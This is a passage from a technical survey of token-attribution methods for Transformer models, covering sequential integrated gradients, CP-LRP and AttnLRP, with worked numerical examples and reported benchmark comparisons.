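With the mask token as baseline, the straight line outperforms the discretized path on all three models. Changing the baseline helped more than changing the path, which weakens the argument that intermediate points that don't correspond to real words are the main problem. Enguehard also showed that the sum doesn't require each coordinate to move in only one direction, so adjusting the anchors is optional. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) proposed another path that stays close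 to real words. They reported better results than existing methods on almost all their measures for sentiment and question answering.

### Sequential integrated gradients

The last method in Enguehard's comparison is his own, sequential integrated gradients, which moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the other words unchanged. The model therefore never receives a sentence in which every word is partway between the mask and its real embedding. He then rescales the scores of all the words in the sentence together.

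Completeness then no longer holds for the sentence. In the two-token example, setting token 1's logit and value to zero and leaving token 2 unchanged gives an output of 2.5, so token 1 scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Doing the same to token 2 gives 0.75, so it scores 1.25. The scores add up to 0.75, not 2, and token 1's score has the opposite sign from its score under ordinary integrated gradients with the same zero baseline.

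The subtraction in this example points to a simplification. Completeness still holds for each word, as Enguehard notes, so a word's score before rescaling is exactly

F(x) − F(x with word i replaced by the baseline token).

That is leave-one-out with the word masked instead of deleted. For a heatmap with one score per word, two forward passes would replace 50 gradient computations, and the integral adds only numerical error. The path matters only for scoring the separate coordinates of each embedding. The equivalence with leave-one-out also helps explain why the method did well in Enguehard's tests, which mask important words and measure the change in the prediction, and why its results were so similar with padding and mask baselines.

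The method is slow because it runs a full set of steps for each word. Enguehard needed about five days to process 2,000 full reviews with BERT on one graphics card. Aghababaei and colleagues measured 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for ordinary integrated gradients, and found that the method improved comprehensiveness only on texts of up to about ten tokens.

### Integrated gradients inside a layer

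*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies integrated gradients to one layer at a time to measure how much each token's vector contributes to each vector in the next layer. Integrated gradients requires a single number as output, but a layer outputs vectors, so the paper uses the distance between an output vector and its value at the baseline. It computes each token's share of each attention head's output and each head's share of the new vector at a given position, then multiplies the two shares and sums over heads. If this works, the result should match the shares obtained by applying integrated gradients to the whole layer at once.

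The choice of baseline arises again in every layer. Suzuki and colleagues use zero and also a baseline that gives every token the vector of the position being explained. With the second baseline, all the value vectors are equal, so the attention weights do not affect the output, as with v = (3, 3) in the example. If the query is at token 2, this baseline gives both tokens the value 5, and the output is 5. Token 1 receives the whole change of −3, which matches leave-one-out, and token 2 scores zero because its value does not change.

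A position's own vector surely contributes something, so the study tries two ways to fill in this missing score. One uses the attention weights. In the example, it sets token 2's score to 3 × 0.25/0.75 = 1, which makes the shares 0.75 and 0.25, equal to the attention weights.

With BERT-base on 1,700 sentences, the two calculations agreed best when both used the position's own vector as the attention baseline, with an average distance of 0.214 between their shares. Filling in the missing score in one of the calculations raised the distance to 0.239. Some of the agreement is probably automatic, because without the fill-in both calculations give the position's own vector a score of zero. The baseline for the later steps of the layer changed the distance by about 0.001 at most. With a zero baseline for the whole layer, the smallest distance was 0.769, but Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing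 distances across different reference baselines.

*LIG* has no target logit, so it cannot explain a particular prediction. Its test shows only whether two versions of integrated gradients agree. Suzuki and colleagues did not use a deletion test to check whether either version identifies what BERT uses.

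## Relevance propagation with attention weights held constant

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass and no baseline. It starts with the value of the target, say a logit of 2, and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. Each neuron's share is then divided among the neurons that feed into it, and so on down to the input embeddings. The share that reaches a neuron is its relevance. A token's relevance is the sum of the relevances of its embedding's coordinates.

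The result depends on the rule for dividing relevance at each kind of layer. Rules for ordinary layers existed by 2015, but they worked badly on attention and normalisation. The main method in this section, which later papers call CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), avoids this problem by treating attention weights and normalisation factors as constants.

### Conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP for image classifiers, and *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017) applied it to text. Bach and colleagues defined the method by constraints instead of a single formula. A neuron sends a portion of its relevance, called a message, to each neuron that feeds into it. The messages it sends must add up to its own relevance, which is the sum of the messages it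 received from above. The total is then the same in every layer:

f(x) = Σ R(top layer) = … = Σ R(input layer).

This property is called conservation. It is stricter than the completeness of integrated gradients, which applies only to the scores at the input.

Conservation doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation, as Bach and colleagues pointed out. In the signed variant of the two-token example, the contributions are 0.75 and −1.25, and the output is −0.5. A rule that splits the output in proportion to the contributions' absolute values gives −0.19 and −0.31. These add up to −0.5, but token 1 gets a negative share even though it raised the output. Splitting in proportion to the signed contributions gives 0.75 and −1.25, which also add up to −0.5.

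### The ε-rule and the identity rule

A linear layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ. The standard LRP rule gives each input the same share of the relevance as it has of the output:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ))] Rⱼ.

The small positive number ε keeps the denominator away from zero and gives the ε-rule its name.

Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 3 with weights 4 and −1. The contributions are 8 and −3, so the output is 5. If the neuron's relevance is 10 and ε is negligible, the inputs receive 8/5 × 10 = 16 and −3/5 × 10 = −6, which add up to 10. The second input lowered the output, so its relevance has the opposite sign to the neuron's.

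If a bias of 5 raises the output from 5 to 10, the inputs receive relevances of 8 and −3, and the bias receives the other 5. LRP doesn't pass the bias's share on to any token, so the tokens' relevances add up exactly to the target only in a model without biases. Arras and colleagues note that one can therefore check an implementation by setting all biases to zero.

A residual connection is a linear layer with weights of 1. If the residual path carries 10 and attention adds 2, a relevance of 12 splits into 10 for the residual path and 2 for attention.

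When contributions nearly cancel, they can receive very large relevances of opposite sign. With contributions of 3.01 and −3, the output is 0.01, and a relevance of 10 splits into 3,010 and −3,000. An ε of 0.1 reduces these to about 274 and −273, but the total falls from 10 to 0.9. This is rarely serious in a stack of linear layers, because a neuron with a tiny output also receives little relevance from above. It becomes serious when some other rule gives a large relevance to a neuron whose value is close to zero.

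An activation function such as GELU has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes all the output's relevance to the input (Rᵢ = Rⱼ). This has the same effect as the single slope f(x)/x in DecompX, including the weakness that a token gets no relevance for switching a ReLU off.

### Early attempts on attention

These two rules are enough for a plain feed-forward network. Attention adds a softmax and products of two computed quantities, such as attention weights and values. Researchers first tried to extend the existing rules to these operations.

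In 2017 Ding and colleagues applied LRP to a translation model with attention. Voita, Talbot and colleagues used the same approach on a Transformer in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). Their rule divides the relevance of a product between the two numbers multiplied, in proportion to those numbers. For a weight of 0.25 and a value of 5, the value gets 95 per cent and the weight 5 per cent, although halving either would halve the product.

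Voita and colleagues used relevance to rank the encoder's heads but did not propagate it down to the tokens. In each layer, a few heads had much more relevance than the rest. Many of these had a recognisable function, such as attending to the next word or to a verb's subject. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model to switch off unneeded heads. Heads with positional and grammatical functions were switched off last, and removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. This supports the relevance ranking of heads, but the ranking was an average over many sentences, which can hide unstable scores in individual sentences.

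Attention multiplies weights by values, and applying the ε-rule separately to each factor also breaks conservation because it distributes the relevance twice. In the two-token example, the weights and the values each receive (0.75, 1.25), for a total of 4 from an output of 2. Achtibat and colleagues proved that the total always doubles. Chefer, Gur and Wolf corrected for this in Transformer attribution by rescaling the two sets of relevances.

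The softmax was harder to fix because an attention logit of zero still produces a positive attention weight. For example, token 2 has a logit of 0 and a weight of 0.25. Chefer, Gur and Wolf used the identity rule, which moves all of a weight's relevance to its logit, and Achtibat and colleagues assume that Ding's group did the same. In 2021 Voita and two co-authors approximated the softmax by a linear function and spread its constant term evenly over the logits. With either method, a logit of zero can receive relevance.

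The trouble appears one step later, when the ε-rule divides that relevance further. Suppose token 2's logit comes from the query (1, 2) and the key (2, −1), ignoring the division by √d. The products of their coordinates are 2 and −2, which sum to 0. With the doubling corrected, token 2's attention weight has a relevance of 0.625, and the identity rule passes this to the logit. If ε is 0.000001, the two products then receive 1,250,000 and −1,250,000. Logits of exactly zero are rare in a real model, but a logit close to zero has a similar effect, and each further layer can enlarge the error.

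Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using a question about how high an Everest expedition climbed in 1922. When they held the attention weights constant, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4. They then tried the identity rule and the evenly spread constant at the softmax, with their own AttnLRP rules everywhere else. The relevances ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. They showed this on only one prompt, but they also saw instabilities in preliminary runs of the two 2021 methods and left both out of their benchmark.

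### Why Gradient×Input loses track of the total

Gradient×Input can't explode in this way, because an input of zero always scores zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, took it as their starting point and showed that it is itself a form of LRP. If a layer turns inputs x into outputs y, the chain rule gives

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ/yⱼ) R(yⱼ).

In a linear layer, the derivative is the weight wᵢⱼ, and the formula becomes the ε-rule with ε = 0. For any other layer, we can sum both sides to check whether the total relevance has changed.

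Multiplying all of a layer's inputs by the same factor shows whether Gradient×Input conserves total relevance, because the sum of each input times its gradient measures how the output responds to this scaling. If the output grows by the same factor, the total is conserved. If it grows by the square of the factor, as a product of two inputs does, the total doubles. If the output stays the same, the total drops to zero.

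Layer normalisation leaves the total close to zero, because stretching a vector barely changes its normalised form. Ali and colleagues calculated the fraction of the relevance that survives:

1 − Var/(ε + Var),

where Var is the variance and ε is now the small constant inside the normalisation, which has nothing to do with the ε-rule. With Var = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about one millionth is left.

Relevance can cancel out in RMSNorm. For example, RMSNorm divides the vector (3, 4) by 3.54, giving (0.85, 1.13). If the target is the first output coordinate, Gradient×Input scores the two inputs 0.54 and −0.54. The second input affects the target only through the divisor. Raising it would increase the divisor and lower the target, so its score is negative, and it exactly cancels the first input's score.

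In a full Transformer, some relevance bypasses each normalisation through the residual connection, so the token scores don't all vanish. But in models that normalise before each sublayer, such as Llama, Gradient×Input assigns each token almost no relevance for what it contributes to the first attention layer.

In an attention head, the total of the scores is wrong by an amount that depends on the covariance between the attention logits and the inputs. In the two-token example, the values contribute 0.75 and 1.25 as before. Raising token 1's logit moves attention towards the smaller value, which changes the output with a slope of 0.75 × (1 − 2) = −0.75. Multiplying this slope by the logit, ln 3, gives −0.824. Token 2's logit is zero, so it adds nothing. The scores are therefore (−0.074, 1.25), which add up to 1.176 instead of the output, 2.

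The missing 0.824 is the covariance of logits and values, computed with the attention weights as probabilities. The average of logit times value is 0.824, and the average logit times the average value is 0.824 × 2 = 1.648, so the covariance is −0.824. It is negative because the larger logit is paired with the smaller value. If the larger logit were paired with the larger value, the total would be too high.

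In real heads, each logit is the product of a query and a key. Each factor contributes −0.824, so the total would fall to 0.352. This is why the covariance appears twice in Ali and colleagues' formula. They concluded that Gradient×Input overstates some heads in the heatmap and understates others.

### Two rules and a shortcut

Ali and colleagues repaired the two layers by treating their troublesome parts as constants. With fixed attention weights, attention is a linear layer, and the ε-rule (with ε = 0) divides the relevance of each output coordinate among the value vectors:

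R(vᵢ) = Σⱼ (Aⱼᵢvᵢ / Σₖ Aⱼₖvₖ) R(oⱼ),

where oⱼ is the head's output at position j. This is the attention rule.

The normalisation rule fixes the divisor at its value for this input. Subtracting the mean is already linear, so the whole step becomes linear. In the RMSNorm example, the scores become (0.85, 0). In the two-token example, the attention rule gives (0.75, 1.25), which sums to 2. In the signed variant, it gives (0.75, −1.25).

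Neither rule needs its own backward code. Deep-learning software can detach a quantity, which stops gradients from flowing through it but leaves its value, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. To compute CP-LRP, a program detaches the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, then runs ordinary Gradient×Input.

Arras and colleagues supplied a full set of proofs that this shortcut matches the rules. For a linear layer, let gⱼ be the gradient of the target with respect to output j, so that output j has the relevance Rⱼ = zⱼgⱼ. The gradient at input i is Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. Multiplying it by the input gives

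xᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ) Rⱼ,

which is the ε-rule with ε = 0. Once the weights and divisors are detached, attention and normalisation are linear too, so the same argument covers them. The program never actually divides by zⱼ, so it needs no stabilising constant.

Arras and colleagues report that early implementations of the shortcut, including the one from Ali's group, did not apply LRP to the activation functions, and that the first complete version for a Transformer appeared in 2023. To correct this, one writes the activation g(z) as z × [g(z)/z] and detaches the fraction. For a ReLU this changes nothing, because its slope is already g(z)/z. For GELU it can change the sign of the relevance. At an input of −1, GELU's output is −0.159 and its slope is −0.083. If the gradient at the output is 1, the output's relevance is −0.159, but plain Gradient×Input gives the neuron's input +0.083.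 The corrected version gives it −0.159.

Newer models require more decisions about what to hold constant. In a Llama feed-forward layer, the network multiplies the activated values by a second set of values, a design Ali and colleagues didn't discuss. Achtibat and colleagues extended the reasoning to this case by holding the activated factor constant and sending all the relevance through the other factor. In mixture-of-experts models, a small softmax chooses and weights several feed-forward networks, and they held those weights constant too.

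With everything detached, the model is a linear function of its embeddings plus bias terms, as it is in DecompX. CP-LRP and DecompX therefore give the same token scores on a model like BERT, apart from how they treat biases, provided both start from the same embeddings. DecompX can score every class in one pass, while CP-LRP needs a new pass for each target but doesn't need to store a vector for every pair of tokens. Because biases hardly affected DecompX's ranking of tokens, its good results in masking tests are also evidence in favour of CP-LRP with the corrected activations.

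### Evidence for the two rules

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation on two small models, one that classified short film-review sentences and one that recognised handwritten digits cut into patches. They plotted the sum of the input scores against the model's output for each example. With both rules, the points lay close to the diagonal, and they attributed the remaining error to biases. The uncorrected activation functions may have added to it. With Gradient×Input, the sums were far from the outputs, and on the digits they were almost anticorrelated with them.

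They then tested each rule separately. In the first test, they started from an input of unknown-word tokens, restored the real tokens from highest score to lowest, and recorded the average probability of the correct class. In the second, they removed tokens from the smallest absolute score upward and measured the squared error in the logits, which should stay low if those tokens didn't matter.

| Method | Full reviews, restoring (higher is better) | Short sentences, restoring | Digits, restoring | Full reviews, removal error (lower is better) | Short sentences, removal error |
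|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.324 | 2.16 | 3.97 |
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.358 | 1.04 | 2.43 |
| GAE | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.426 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.942 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.942 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| Both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.948 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

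The two rules together gave the best result in both tests on all nine datasets, which also included tweets, dialogue and molecules. Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule, as expected if Gradient×Input loses nearly everything there. The attention rule did little by itself and made some results slightly worse, including the first test on full reviews. It helped more clearly when added to the normalisation rule, reducing the removal error on short sentences from 1.78 to 1.56.

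On the digits, conservation was a poor guide to quality. Gradient×Input scored 0.942 and the repaired method 0.948, although the Gradient×Input totals ran almost opposite to the model's output. A method can get the total badly wrong and still rank the inputs well. Conservation matters more to someone who wants to interpret the relevance scores themselves, for instance to say that a word supplied a third of the logit.

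The models in these tests were weak by current standards. The sentence classifier was 81.3 per cent accurate, compared with 92.9 per cent for the BERT model in the DecompX experiments, and the graph models had two layers. In later tests on larger models, CP-LRP usually still outperformed Gradient×Input.

Achtibat and colleagues compared Gradient×Input with CP-LRP on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They removed tokens in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's logit. A larger area is better. On film reviews, the area was 0.12 for Gradient×Input and 1.72 for CP-LRP. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text, it was 0.18 and 7.85, respectively.

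In 2025, Arras and colleagues tested whether the methods could find a verb's subject in more than 28,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each sentence had at least one distracting noun of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb. The attribution target was the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form. Their version of LRP included the correction for activation functions. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the subject.

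| Model | Random | Gradient×Input | Gradient length | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.149 | 0.316 | 0.718 | 0.637 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.360 | 0.408 | 0.546 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.326 | 0.407 | 0.366 | 0.533 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.326 | 0.413 | 0.311 | 0.622 |

CP-LRP clearly improved on Gradient×Input for every model. On BERT, though, ranking tokens by the length of their gradient, which also takes little compute, did better than both. The test assumes that the model relied on the subject, which is likely for correct answers but not certain.

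Using both rules doesn't slow the calculation down. On the short film-review sentences, Ali and colleagues measured an average of 0.017 seconds for Gradient×Input and 0.012 seconds with both rules. The time is shorter because the software has fewer gradients to compute.

Ali and colleagues also used CP-LRP to look for bias in DistilBERT. They explained the difference between its positive and negative sentiment logits and collected the relevance scores of people's names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names that contributed most to a positive prediction included "lee", "barry" and "coen", while "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" contributed to a negative one. These word-level scores are more informative than counts of how often a name occurs in positive reviews. But the data are film reviews, and the score of a name like "coen" may reflect the reputation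 of particular film-makers, so the scores alone don't show whether the model responds to ethnicity.

### No relevance for queries and keys

Because CP-LRP holds attention weights constant, queries and keys receive no relevance. It assigns relevance to the information the model gathered from each position, but does not explain why the model attended to those positions.

Suppose the query in the two-token example comes from a third word, "first", which contributes no value. With this query, the model gives token 1 a weight of 0.75. Replacing "first" with "second" swaps the two weights and raises the output from 2 to 4. The word "first" therefore strongly affects the output, but it receives zero relevance. In a deep model, such a word may still receive some relevance where an earlier layer uses its value vector, but it receives none for its effect on later queries.

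Leaving out this part can also give a token the wrong sign. Token 1, for example, has a relevance of 0.75 but a leave-one-out score of −3. Similarly, when a model relies on the wrong paragraph of a document, CP-LRP can show that the answer came from that paragraph, but the words that drew the model's attention there may not stand out in the heatmap.

Holding factors constant leaves more of the computation unexplained in models with more multiplicative parts. Achtibat and colleagues checked how often the most relevant token belonged to the correct answer in a question-answering task. With Flan-T5-XL, an encoder–decoder model with ordinary attention, CP-LRP succeeded 91 per cent of the time and Gradient×Input 60 per cent. With Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, CP-LRP succeeded only 50 per cent of the time and Gradient×Input 56 per cent. Achtibat and colleagues attribute CP-LRP's poor result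 to Mixtral's gated feed-forward layers and its routing between experts, which add more factors that CP-LRP must hold constant. AttnLRP instead sends part of the relevance through these factors, including the softmax. The test measures agreement with a marked answer, so it is weaker evidence than a test that removes tokens.

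## Relevance propagation through the softmax, queries and keys

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., ICML 2024) sends part of the relevance through the attention weights and the softmax to the queries and keys, which receive none under CP-LRP. It splits the relevance equally between the two factors of every product, so the total doesn't double as it did in earlier attempts. It also lets some relevance drop out at the softmax, which avoids the enormous scores those attempts produced.

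### Straight-line approximations

The rules come from first-order Taylor expansions, which approximate a curved function by a straight line that touches it at a chosen reference point. For a layer with inputs xᵢ, each output takes the form

fⱼ(x) = Σᵢ Jⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ,

where Jⱼᵢ is the slope of output j with respect to input i at the reference point. The remainder bⱼ is whatever the other terms leave out, including the error of the approximation. Each input then receives relevance in proportion to its term:

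Rᵢ = Σⱼ (Jⱼᵢxᵢ / fⱼ(x)) Rⱼ,

with the usual small ε in the denominator.

For a linear layer, whose remainder is the ordinary bias, this is the ε-rule. For activation functions, AttnLRP keeps the identity rule.

The derivation doesn't determine the reference point or what happens to the remainder's share of the relevance. A rule can leave that share with the remainder, divide it equally among the inputs, or drop the remainder and rescale the other terms. Rescaling can flip the sign of every score if the sum of those terms has the opposite sign from the output. AttnLRP makes different choices for different layers.

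### Half to each factor

The product ab has slope b with respect to a and slope a with respect to b. Multiplying each factor by its slope therefore gives two terms, both equal to ab. They add up to 2ab, so the remainder is −ab. Splitting the remainder equally leaves each factor with ab − ab/2 = ab/2, half of the relevance. Dropping the remainder also gives each factor half, because the two terms are equal. With N factors, each receives 1/N of the relevance, regardless of the factors' sizes.

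Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every order of adding the inputs to a baseline, lead to the same rule. If the baseline is zero, the product stays at zero until the last factor is added, so that factor receives the whole amount. Each factor is last in the same number of orders, so all of them receive equal shares.

This second argument depends on the zero baseline, which is questionable for an attention weight because a softmax never produces an exact zero. In the two-token example, token 2 has a weight of 0.25 and a value of 5. Suppose the weight's baseline is 0.5, an equal split between the tokens, and the value's baseline is still 0. The Shapley calculation then gives −0.625 to the weight and 1.875 to the value. Halving is a reasonable convention, but other baselines would justify other splits.

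A matrix product such as attention weights times values is a sum of products. AttnLRP first uses the ε-rule to divide the output's relevance among the terms of the sum, then halves each term's share. For the output at position j and coordinate p, leaving out ε,

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ (Aⱼᵢvᵢₚ / 2oⱼₚ) R(oⱼₚ),

R(vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (Aⱼᵢvᵢₚ / 2oⱼₚ) R(oⱼₚ).

In the two-token example, the terms are 0.75 and 1.25, and the output's relevance is 2. The attention weights receive (0.375, 0.625) and the values receive the same, so the total is still 2.

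### The softmax rule

For the softmax, AttnLRP takes the expansion at the actual attention logits. The slope of weight aⱼ is aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) with respect to its own logit and −aⱼaᵢ with respect to another token's logit zᵢ. When these slopes go into the general formula, the division by aⱼ cancels the first factor and leaves

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σₖ R(aₖ)).

The relevance of the weights adds up to 1 in the example. Token 1's logit is ln 3, or 1.099, so it receives 1.099 × (0.375 − 0.75 × 1) = −0.412. Token 2's logit is zero and receives nothing. Adding the relevance of the values gives the token scores:

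| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the value | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Through the attention logit | −0.412 | 0 | −0.412 |
| AttnLRP score | −0.037 | 0.625 | 0.588 |
| CP-LRP score | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |

The remaining 1.412 of the output's 2 stays with the remainder and reaches no token.

Ali and colleagues argue that a rule should not lose relevance in this way. Achtibat and colleagues agree for products and for RMSNorm, which output zero when their inputs are zero. But a softmax of N zeros gives every token a weight of 1/N. Achtibat and colleagues compare this nonzero output to a bias, which LRP doesn't credit to the inputs either.

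The comparison with a bias is imperfect because the remainder also contains the approximation error, and its share of the output changes with the input. If the two attention weights swap places, the output is 4 and the scores are 0.125 and 2.287. The remainder is then 1.588, or 40 per cent of the output, down from 71 per cent. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses the AttnLRP rules on models that process both images and text, leaves the remainder out on the grounds that it contains no information specific to the input, but in this example its size does depend on the input. AttnLRP scores therefore can't support a statement such as "this word supplied a third of the logit".

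In return, the scores stay stable. The rule multiplies by zᵢ, so a logit close to zero receives little relevance, and dividing by that logit in the next step does not inflate the scores. Suppose token 2's logit is 0.001, the sum of two query–key products, 2.001 and −2. AttnLRP gives the logit a relevance of about 0.0004, which splits into 0.75 and −0.75. Under the identity rule, the products would receive about 1,250 and −1,250.

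The rule treats a logit of zero as neutral, as integrated gradients does with a zero baseline. With the equivalent logits (0, −ln 3), token 2's logit receives the −0.412. The scores for tokens 1 and 2 then become 0.375 and 0.213, which reverses their ranking.

### Why token 1's score is negative

Token 1 contributes +0.375 through its value, but attending to it draws weight away from token 2, whose value is larger. A small increase in token 1's logit changes the output at a rate of

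a₁(v₁ − o) = 0.75 × (1 − 2) = −0.75.

AttnLRP multiplies this slope by the logit, 1.099, and halves the result, which gives −0.412. In general, a positive logit has negative relevance if the token's value pulls the output below the head's average, and positive relevance if it pulls the output above it. Leave-one-out also gives token 1 a negative score, but a very different one, −3 compared with −0.037.

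The sign of such a small score depends on the decision to halve. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use the same approximation of the softmax, which they describe as stable but not conservative. They replace the fixed halves with adjustable weights on the value, query and key paths that sum to 1. In this scheme, CP-LRP puts all the weight on the value path, while AttnLRP puts a half on the value path and a quarter each on the query and key paths. If the value path had a weight of 53 per cent instead of 50, token 1's score would be slightly positive.

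In this single layer, the AttnLRP scores are half the Gradient×Input scores, which were −0.074 and 1.25. The methods diverge in a full model because AttnLRP preserves relevance at normalisation layers and halves it again at every further product. Repeated halving also changes the balance between routes through the model. Information that reaches the prediction through the value vectors of three successive attention layers receives an eighth of the relevance that CP-LRP would give it on that route, while relevance on the residual path is not halved.

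### From attention logits to queries and keys

An attention logit is a sum of products between the coordinates of a query and a key. AttnLRP applies the matrix-product rule again, so the query and the key each receive half of the logit's relevance. The relevance then passes back through the query and key matrices to their input vectors.

Propagating relevance through the softmax, queries and keys gives a score to words that direct attention without supplying content. In the earlier example, the query word "first" scored zero under CP-LRP. It now receives half of −0.412, or −0.206, which is correctly negative because the word steers the model towards the smaller value. The other half goes to token 1's key, so token 1 scores 0.375 − 0.206 = 0.169. Token 1's score was negative in the table only because the example counts all of the logit's relevance towards token 1.

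The softmax rule becomes much less informative when a head attends almost entirely to one token, because the softmax's slopes are then close to zero. With logits of (10, 0), the output is about 1 and token 1's logit has a relevance of about −0.001, even though moving the attention to token 2 would raise the output to 5. Some relevance still reaches the tokens through the values, but the heatmap shows almost nothing about why the head attended to token 1.

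The same problem is worse at the model's final softmax, which has no value path. If the model is almost certain of its prediction, the rule can stop nearly all the relevance there. Achtibat and colleagues therefore start from a logit. To explain a probability instead, they suggest raising the temperature, the number that divides the logits before the softmax. This flattens the distribution and keeps the slopes away from zero, but they did not test this approach.

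Two of their examples show the effect of including queries and keys. For the question about the 1922 Everest expedition, AttnLRP gave the highest score to the token with the correct figure, while CP-LRP concentrated on the start-of-sequence token and also highlighted words such as "attracts". When Mixtral was asked where Normandy is and answered "France", AttnLRP gave the highest score to "France" in the source text and CP-LRP to "Normandy". Both AttnLRP heatmaps are easier to read, but this is evidence only of plausibility. The word "Normandy" surely helped the model find the answer, so a high score for it isn't an error in itself.

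### Normalisation

AttnLRP uses the identity rule for the division inside a normalisation layer, so each output coordinate's relevance passes unchanged to the matching input coordinate. This gives the same scores as holding the divisor constant, as CP-LRP does. AttnLRP applies the ε-rule to the layer's linear steps, such as subtracting the mean.

Ali and colleagues introduced the constant divisor because an expansion at the actual input loses nearly all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from an expansion at zero. Each output of the division is xⱼ/g(x), where the divisor g depends on all the coordinates. The derivative of this output with respect to any other coordinate contains xⱼ as a factor, so it vanishes at zero. Coordinate j therefore receives all the relevance, including the remainder's share.

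Zero is a poor reference point for a linear approximation of a normalisation layer. With a stabilising constant of 10⁻⁶ in RMSNorm, the slope there is 1,000. For the vector (3, 4), the linear approximation predicts a first output of 3,000, while the layer produces 0.85. The rule assigns the remainder, which makes up the difference, to the same coordinate. The derivation is therefore better read as a way to fit a rule that already worked into the Taylor framework than as independent support for the rule. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and others in which changing the reference point implied by an LRP rule changed which evidence received relevance in the heatmap.

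### Gated layers and mixtures of experts

AttnLRP also halves the relevance at the products in Llama's feed-forward layers, which compute

SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x,

where SiLU is a smooth activation function. The first factor works as a gate that controls how much of the second gets through. If one coordinate of the product has a relevance of 4, AttnLRP gives 2 to each factor. The identity rule passes the gate's 2 through the SiLU, and the ε-rule takes both halves down to x. Under CP-LRP, a word that opened the gate gets no relevance for doing so.

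For each token, Mixtral's router scores the feed-forward networks, keeps only the few with the highest scores, and weights their outputs. AttnLRP divides the relevance among the chosen networks according to their contributions, then splits each share equally between the network's output and its routing weight. The softmax rule propagates the routing weight's half to the router's scores, and the ε-rule propagates it from there to the token's vector. The rejected networks receive no relevance, so the heatmap can't show which words led to their rejection.

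| Operation | AttnLRP | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | ε-rule | ε-rule |
| Activation function | Identity rule | Identity rule |
| Division in a normalisation layer | Identity rule | Divisor held constant, with the same result |
| Attention weights × values | ε-rule, then half to each | All to the values |
| Attention softmax | Taylor rule, remainder keeps a part | No relevance |
| Queries × keys | ε-rule, then half to each | No relevance |
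| Gated feed-forward layer | Half to each factor | All to the ungated factor |
| Expert output × routing weight | Half to each | All to the expert output |

In an ablation on Mixtral's question-answering test, adding the new attention rules raised CP-LRP's success rate from 50 to 70 per cent. Adding the gating rule raised it to 78 per cent, and adding the routing rule raised it to 96 per cent. Jantsch and colleagues argue for more flexibility in the gating rule too, and weight the gate and the other factor separately instead of giving each half the relevance.

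AttnLRP also has no rule for some operations, such as merging neighbouring patches between layers or restricting attention to small windows, which many newer vision Transformers do. If a program uses plain gradients for these operations, it can lose relevance in the normalisation layers, just as Gradient×Input does. Nishankar and colleagues tested five such models and found that the total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The heatmaps still highlighted the right objects, so checking whether the brightest pixel lies on the object would not have revealed the error.

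They sort all the operations in these models into four types, each with one rule: linear maps, products of two computed quantities, normalisations or gates, and steps that only rearrange numbers. Merging patches, for example, is treated as a linear map applied to several joined tokens. For attention, they return to the CP-LRP rule because they prioritise preserving total relevance. A new way of mixing tokens, such as the recurrence in state-space models, would need a fifth rule.

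### Noise in vision Transformers

With the rules described so far, Achtibat and colleagues found that heatmaps were clean for language models but noisy for vision Transformers. They attribute the noise to gradient shattering, in which the gradient of a deep network changes erratically between nearly identical inputs. It is unclear why language models don't have this problem, though Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the discrete nature of text may help.

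To reduce the noise, they replace the ε-rule in some layers with the γ-rule, an existing LRP rule that strengthens the contributions with the same sign as the output. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to output j and zⱼ is positive,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γΣₖzₖⱼ⁺)] Rⱼ,

where ⁺ sets negative numbers to zero. For a negative output, the rule strengthens the negative contributions instead. With γ = 0 it is the ε-rule, and with a very large γ it ignores opposing contributions completely.

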